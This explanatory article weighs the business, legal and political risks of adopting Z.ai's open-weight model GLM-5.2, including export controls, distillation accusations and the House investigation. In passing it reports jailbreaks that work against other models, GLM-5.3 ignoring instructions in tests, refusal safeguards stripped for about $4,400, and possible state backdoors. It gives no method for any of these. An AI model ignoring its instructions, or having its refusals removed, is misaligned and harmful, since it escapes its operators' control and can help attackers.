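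GLM-5.2 may not be unusual in how it handles dangerous requests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that open-weight models behaved worst in a new comparison of AI agents. Upgrading to GLM-5.3 may not help much, since AsiaOne reported that it repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's tests. The non-profit Far.ai also found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix those centrally, while the tutoring site would have to fix its own copy of GLM-5.2.

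The law on who is liable when a chatbot causes harm is unsettled, but a company that offers one to the public is likely to be the first target of a claim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case is only a rough guide because it involved a few hundred dollars and an answer that was wrong but not dangerous.

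In Europe, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can generally claim from the company that sold it under its own name, even when the fault was in a component from another supplier. Lawyers will no doubt dispute when a harmful answer counts as a defect. An adopter who has to pay is unlikely to recover the money from Z.ai, because Z.ai supplies GLM-5.2 without any guarantee. Customers of Anthropic or OpenAI could try to recover it under their contract, though such contracts usually limit what the supplier will pay.

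## Its maker's ties to the Chinese state and the American response

A company that isolates GLM-5.2, filters its answers and reviews its code may still distrust Z.ai. American officials have accused Z.ai of helping the Chinese military and of copying American models. The accusations don't change how the published weights behave, but they do affect how far to trust Z.ai about things nobody can check, and either could give the US government a reason to restrict the model.

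### Why Z.ai is on the Entity List

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, as Z.ai then called itself, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025. The department said they were helping to modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and wouldn't substantially affect its business.

The department didn't publish its evidence, and it rarely does. Officials can list a company if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it acts against American security or foreign policy, or may well do so. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. The listing shows that officials were suspicious of Zhipu, but outsiders can't judge how good their reasons were.

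The list restricts what people may send to Z.ai. Anyone supplying it with goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, so an Nvidia dealer can't sell it chips without one. But the list doesn't forbid Americans to buy from Z.ai or use its products. A programmer in Denver who downloads GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face sends Z.ai nothing, so he or she doesn't need a licence, and neither does an American host that rents the model out. Export controls can't stop people from downloading weights that anyone can copy, as Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) points out.

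Customers of Z.ai's own service face more legal risk. Exports to a company on the US Entity List usually require a licence, even for ordinary items that most foreign buyers can receive without one. A firm's unpublished source code can be such an item, so if a programmer pastes it into Z.ai's coding tool, the firm may have exported it without a licence.

The answer could depend on whether the listing covers the Singapore affiliate that runs the service. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. Two months later, during a trade truce with China, it suspended that change for a year. A firm would need current legal advice before sending Z.ai anything it hasn't already published.

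### State investors

State-owned investors have put a good deal of money into Z.ai. In March 2025 alone, the company announced more than 1 billion yuan from a group that included two Hangzhou city funds, 500 million from Huafa (a conglomerate owned by the city of Zhuhai), and 300 million from Chengdu. The total was at least 1.8 billion yuan, or about $250 million, more than twice Z.ai's 2025 revenue, though some of the Hangzhou group's money may have come from private investors. That June, OpenAI, a competitor, put total state-backed investment in Z.ai at over $1.4 billion.

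Z.ai also has private backers, including Alibaba, Tencent and a Saudi fund, and its shares now trade in Hong Kong. Chinese cities often invest in start-ups to attract jobs and tax revenue, so a city's stake doesn't show that officials choose what the company trains. Such stakes also add little to concerns about espionage, since China's intelligence law applies to private companies too.

State money matters more to the argument about unfair competition. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee wrote in November 2026 that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing are helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some American AI companies also lose a lot of money, but their investors eventually expect a profit, whereas a government may accept losses in return for influence.

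### The Cyberspace Force's visits

The two House committees devoted an annex of their report to Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. According to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, the committees found that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

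In American intelligence reports, moderate confidence usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for a firmer judgement. The public account does not establish whether the visitors were giving orders, buying software or watching a demonstration. The report has a classified annex, which may contain more detail.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so nothing the visitors asked for in August can have affected them, though earlier visits could have. Those visits make it somewhat more plausible that someone in the Chinese state could ask Z.ai to plant a backdoor, which was the main premise of that argument, but they aren't evidence that anyone did.

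IANS also describes an October 2024 military procurement notice for GLM models that would run on an army office network, where staff could adapt them. This fits the reason the Commerce Department gave three months later. But the notice doesn't show that Zhipu sold the army anything. Zhipu had already published the weights of some GLM models, and the army could have downloaded those without its help. A similar request in May 2026 listed models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not GLM.

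Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese defence researchers have also used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI for defence purposes. This use is not evidence that OpenAI works for the Chinese army. The visits are better evidence of a tie than the procurement notice, because they involved the company itself.

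### The distillation charge

Graphistry's researchers first suggested in June that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on American models' answers. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar charge against Z.ai and five other Chinese companies.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say it was carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness". They accuse the companies of hiding behind middlemen known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and of buying premium subscriptions in bulk for whole teams to share. They say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese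 AI firms*, calls this level of detail about each company unusual.

The charge makes Graphistry's suspicion considerably more credible. It involves the same two model families, and the dates fit a model released in June. Z.ai could have used earlier versions of Opus, which had been available for months, instead of Opus 4.8, which was then nearly new. The agencies can also ask OpenAI and Anthropic for account records, while a testing company can only study a model's answers. Outsiders don't have those records, so they have to trust the agencies.

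Billions of tokens cost surprisingly little. At GPT-5.5's list price in June, a billion output tokens cost

1,000 × $30 = $30,000.

Five billion tokens would cost $150,000, about 0.14% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue. They would equal less than 0.02% of the 28.5 trillion tokens in GLM-5's initial training text. They could still matter, because developers mostly use such answers in later training, where far less text has a large effect on how a model reasons and writes code.

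Two analysts doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get started on reasoning, but credits DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. Chan (2026) argues in a Brookings Institution explainer, *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, that the small gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is hard to explain by copying alone. Neither analyst examines how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2. At least one part of the model's engineering, the shared indexers that reduce computation on long texts, couldn't have come from collecting Claude's answers.

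Z.ai didn't respond when Axios asked about Graphistry's claim. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry answered the agencies the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

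The ministry was right that distillation is common, and the American agencies agree. The agencies object to disguised access and broken terms of use, which a defence of the technique doesn't address. Fedasiuk makes the same distinction. He wants sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but no ban on distillation. He thinks nobody could enforce a ban, because any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

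An adopter who downloads GLM-5.2 hasn't broken OpenAI's terms, even if Z.ai did. American trade-secret law can apply to people who knowingly use stolen secrets, and a company would now find it hard to claim it hadn't heard the accusation. But a plaintiff would first have to show that a model's answers were secrets, even though OpenAI sells them to the public. Sanctions on Z.ai are a more realistic worry than a lawsuit against its users.

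American laboratories are also cutting off access to their models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut Moonshot out, and that it has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. According to the same Reuters report, Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is running late. In June, Z.ai's founder expected to have an open model that rivalled Fable before the end of the year. The delay would make sense if Z.ai depended on answers from American models that it can no longer get, but a shortage of chips or extra safety work would explain it equally well.

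### What Z.ai gains when a host pays it nothing

When Fireworks serves GLM-5.2 to a customer, Z.ai receives neither money nor the customer's text. Z.ai may lose a sale, since The Next Web (2026) found that other hosts charged less for the model than Z.ai did.

Z.ai does gain publicity. Brian Armstrong, who runs the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, posted in June that his company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM models, according to Fortune (2026). Some readers of such posts will buy Z.ai's coding subscription. Popularity also helps keep the share price high, which makes it cheaper to raise money for the next model. Outside engineers also adapt free software to GLM's design and report its faults.

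The Chinese government may also gain. The House chairmen write that China's cabinet, the State Council, ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who recommend combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning arrangements that foreign users would find hard to leave. On 12 June, the day before GLM-5.2 came out, CNAS (2026) argued that wide use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

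Users can switch from GLM-5.2 to another model fairly easily, and one more user on an American server adds only slightly to Z.ai's reputation or to Chinese influence. But someone who objects on principle to helping either can reasonably refuse the model, even when Z.ai receives no money.

### The House investigation

The two committees opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and to Cursor's maker, Anysphere. They added the food delivery company DoorDash in July. The letter to DoorDash cited a post by a DoorDash founder, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The article also quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

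According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered where the models come from, how their makers trained them and how companies acquire them. The committees also asked whether American businesses have to choose between expensive, closed domestic models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff, who also reviewed written answers and internal test records. The committees received classified briefings, consulted leading AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics. Readers can't check much of this, and American AI developers have a stake in how Congress treats their Chinese competitors. The companies' descriptions of their own use are probably the strongest evidence. The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew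 Garbarino, published the result, "Beijing's AI Playbook", on 20 November.

They reached five findings:

1. **American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track.** Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public library over the previous year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a thousand of them may come from curious students and a single one may serve a million customers.
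2. **Price, flexibility and near-leading performance drive adoption.** In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
3. **Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models.** Here the chairmen rely on the September advisory. They also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories, which they present as reported, not confirmed.
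4. **Beijing deliberately uses free models to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge.** The chairmen point to state support, low prices and new licences that require some large users to negotiate.
5. **The risks are growing.** The chairmen cite the research on insecure code and Zhipu's newest model, whose rate of refusing dangerous requests fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% after changes that cost an estimated $4,400.

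The model in the fifth finding must be GLM-5.3, because the assessments the chairmen cite date from September. GLM-5.2 is less capable at hacking, and nobody has published the same measurement for it. But its weights are just as easy to modify, so removing its refusals probably wouldn't cost much more.

The fourth finding combines two claims that need separate evidence. State policy clearly encourages open models, and some Chinese companies have tightened their licences. But giving a product away to win customers and charging for it later is an ordinary commercial strategy, and Z.ai would have reason to follow it without instructions from Beijing.

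None of the companies appears to have relied on GLM-5.2 for the uses the committees describe in detail:

| Company | Chinese models | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant for guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot, which Fortune identifies as Kimi | The foundation of Composer 2, the main model in Cursor |
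| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various systems, one of which might take six months to convert to another model |

DoorDash's 25 model families may include GLM, since its engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. As Bot Mutiny explains, DoorDash counted any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and running costs, so it may have spent as little as $125,000 on all 25.

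Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies had broken the law. The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This matters for GLM-5.2 because data leaks are probably most companies' first objection.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, share information about threats and punish illicit copying. They also propose a standard for tracing a model's origin and an AI bill of materials. The strictest proposal would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk jobs in critical infrastructure, with narrow exceptions for federal uses. Under that proposal, a software firm with no government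 customers could still use GLM-5.2, but a water company probably couldn't use it to help run its pumps.

### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen compare Chinese AI models with the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, interviewed for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), predicted that companies would "as always" ignore security to save money upfront.

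Chinese models have spread for the same reasons, but they are harder to detect and inspect than network equipment. A telephone company can find a Huawei radio by looking at the mast, but a renamed model inside another company's product, as in Cursor, is much harder to spot. Engineers at a British centre spent years examining Huawei's source code and found plenty of careless work, but nobody can read GLM-5.2's weights that way.

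The comparison with Huawei is weaker on the maker's control. Network equipment needs software updates, and often the maker's engineers, for as long as it is in service. If relations between China and the United States broke down, Beijing could in theory order Huawei to send a harmful update. Z.ai can't send anything to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, so anything harmful in the copy has been there since the download.

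That protection depends on how a company uses the model. A customer of Z.ai's API is in much the same position as a telephone company, because Z.ai can change the model behind the service at any time. A firm that installs every new GLM release also accepts updates from Z.ai, but it can test each release first and keep the old one.

Replacement should be much cheaper too. Removing a radio means buying a new one and sending a crew up a mast. DoorDash told the committees that it could move away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that the slowest case might take six months. If that case occupied five engineers at $20,000 a month each, it would cost

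5 × 6 × $20,000 = $600,000.

That is a real expense, but a company of DoorDash's size can afford it. A company can't plan to replace GLM-5.2 if it doesn't know a supplier has put the model in its software, so the bill of materials is the recommendation that follows most directly from the Huawei story.

### What is law and what is only a threat

No federal law appears to stop a private American company from using GLM-5.2. Existing US restrictions mostly concern government use of DeepSeek. New York, Texas and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the defence act that became law that December requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The House chairmen want the federal government to extend its restrictions to other Chinese developers. Some existing rules may already be broad enough to cover Z.ai, so a defence contractor or state agency has to check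 the ones that apply to it.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a private American user |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Z.ai | In force | May use the model, but needs a licence to send Z.ai many things |
| Government restrictions on DeepSeek | In force | Little, unless the user works for a government customer with wider rules |
| Exclusion of Chinese models from federal work and critical infrastructure | The House chairmen's recommendation | Nothing yet |
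| A State Department study of Chinese AI | A draft bill in the House | Nothing directly |
| Sanctions on laboratories that copied American models | A threat | Could end most dealings with Z.ai |
| A ban on the most advanced Chinese models | Under discussion in July, according to press reports | Could end American hosting |

The draft bill would give the State Department 180 days to compare Chinese AI with American systems and identify the leading companies, according to Dang's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities*.

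On 21 July, according to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft" and said the government was finding the "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. The next day, the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable. The September advisory later added Z.ai to the list of accused companies.

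Full Treasury sanctions go much further than the Entity List. They freeze a foreign company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do almost any business with it, so if Z.ai were sanctioned, an American firm would have to cancel its subscription. The sanctions might not cover the free model weights, because sanctions law exempts information, such as books and films, and courts don't seem to have decided whether weights qualify.

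The Commerce Department could also ban GLM-5.2 under its power to block technology from rival countries. In 2024 it used that power to stop Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, from selling its software or sending updates to American customers, but it didn't penalise people who kept using their copies. Those customers had good reason to switch anyway, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A copy of GLM-5.2 would keep working as well as before, so a similar ban would mainly hurt the hosts and their customers.

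Fedasiuk describes two camps in Washington, one that wants to restrict or ban Chinese models and one that warns this would hurt software developers and denies that anyone has stolen anything. In August he thought the administration still supported open-source software while trying to punish covert copying. Sanctions aimed at fraud would be much easier on adopters than a ban on the models. But Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, is among the accused companies, so even his narrower policy could affect it.

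### Allied governments

America's allies have also focused on DeepSeek. In early 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked its app over the handling of personal data, and Australia removed it from government devices. The Czech cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's products that July, but made an exception for open models that run locally without contacting the company's servers. The case for self-hosting GLM-5.2 rests on the same reasoning.

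The European Union's AI Act treats Chinese models the same as others. It requires developers of general-purpose models in the European market to publish a summary of their training content, even if the model is free. A good summary would tell adopters more than Z.ai's technical report does. Stricter safety duties generally begin at 10²⁵ training operations. The rough estimate for GLM-5's first stage of training was 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so GLM-5.2 may fall just below the threshold, though its later training would bring it closer.

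The House chairmen present attacks in South Korea as a warning. Attackers broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial firms within days of each other in late September and early October. The chairmen cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The attacks show how criminals can use open weights, but the banks couldn't have prevented them by refusing to use Chinese models.

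European adopters also have to consider American policy. Britain initially allowed Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, but in July 2020 it ordered the removal of Huawei equipment by the end of 2027, after American sanctions had disrupted the company's chip supply. If the United States sanctioned Z.ai, a German bank with a branch in New York would probably drop GLM-5.2 even if the German government had no objection.

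### American alternatives

Restrictions would hurt businesses less if they could download a good American model. The House chairmen said in November that American developers had yet to match the combination of price, performance and flexibility that draws companies to Chinese models. Williams (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of relying on leading closed models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

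Chan explains why that could happen even if American models stay ahead. He estimates that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a fraction of the cost, and thinks the contest will depend partly on who uses the technology and for what. The 90% figure is rough, and some jobs require the capabilities that Chinese models lack, though sorting support messages or converting old code may not.

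On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an American open-weight model. Amazon promotes it as an alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Those results don't show whether Ergo is better than GLM-5.2, which is older and weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a firm choosing between Ergo and GLM-5.2 would have to try both on its own work.

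An American open-weight model such as Ergo would satisfy people who object to Z.ai's ties with the Chinese state, but not those who fear that criminals will strip out a model's safeguards, because they could do that to Ergo too. A product with an American name may also have partly Chinese origins. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt partly on data from Chinese models, and Cursor's customers were using Moonshot's technology without knowing it at first. Anyone who wants to avoid Chinese models on principle has to ask the supplier what it built its model from.
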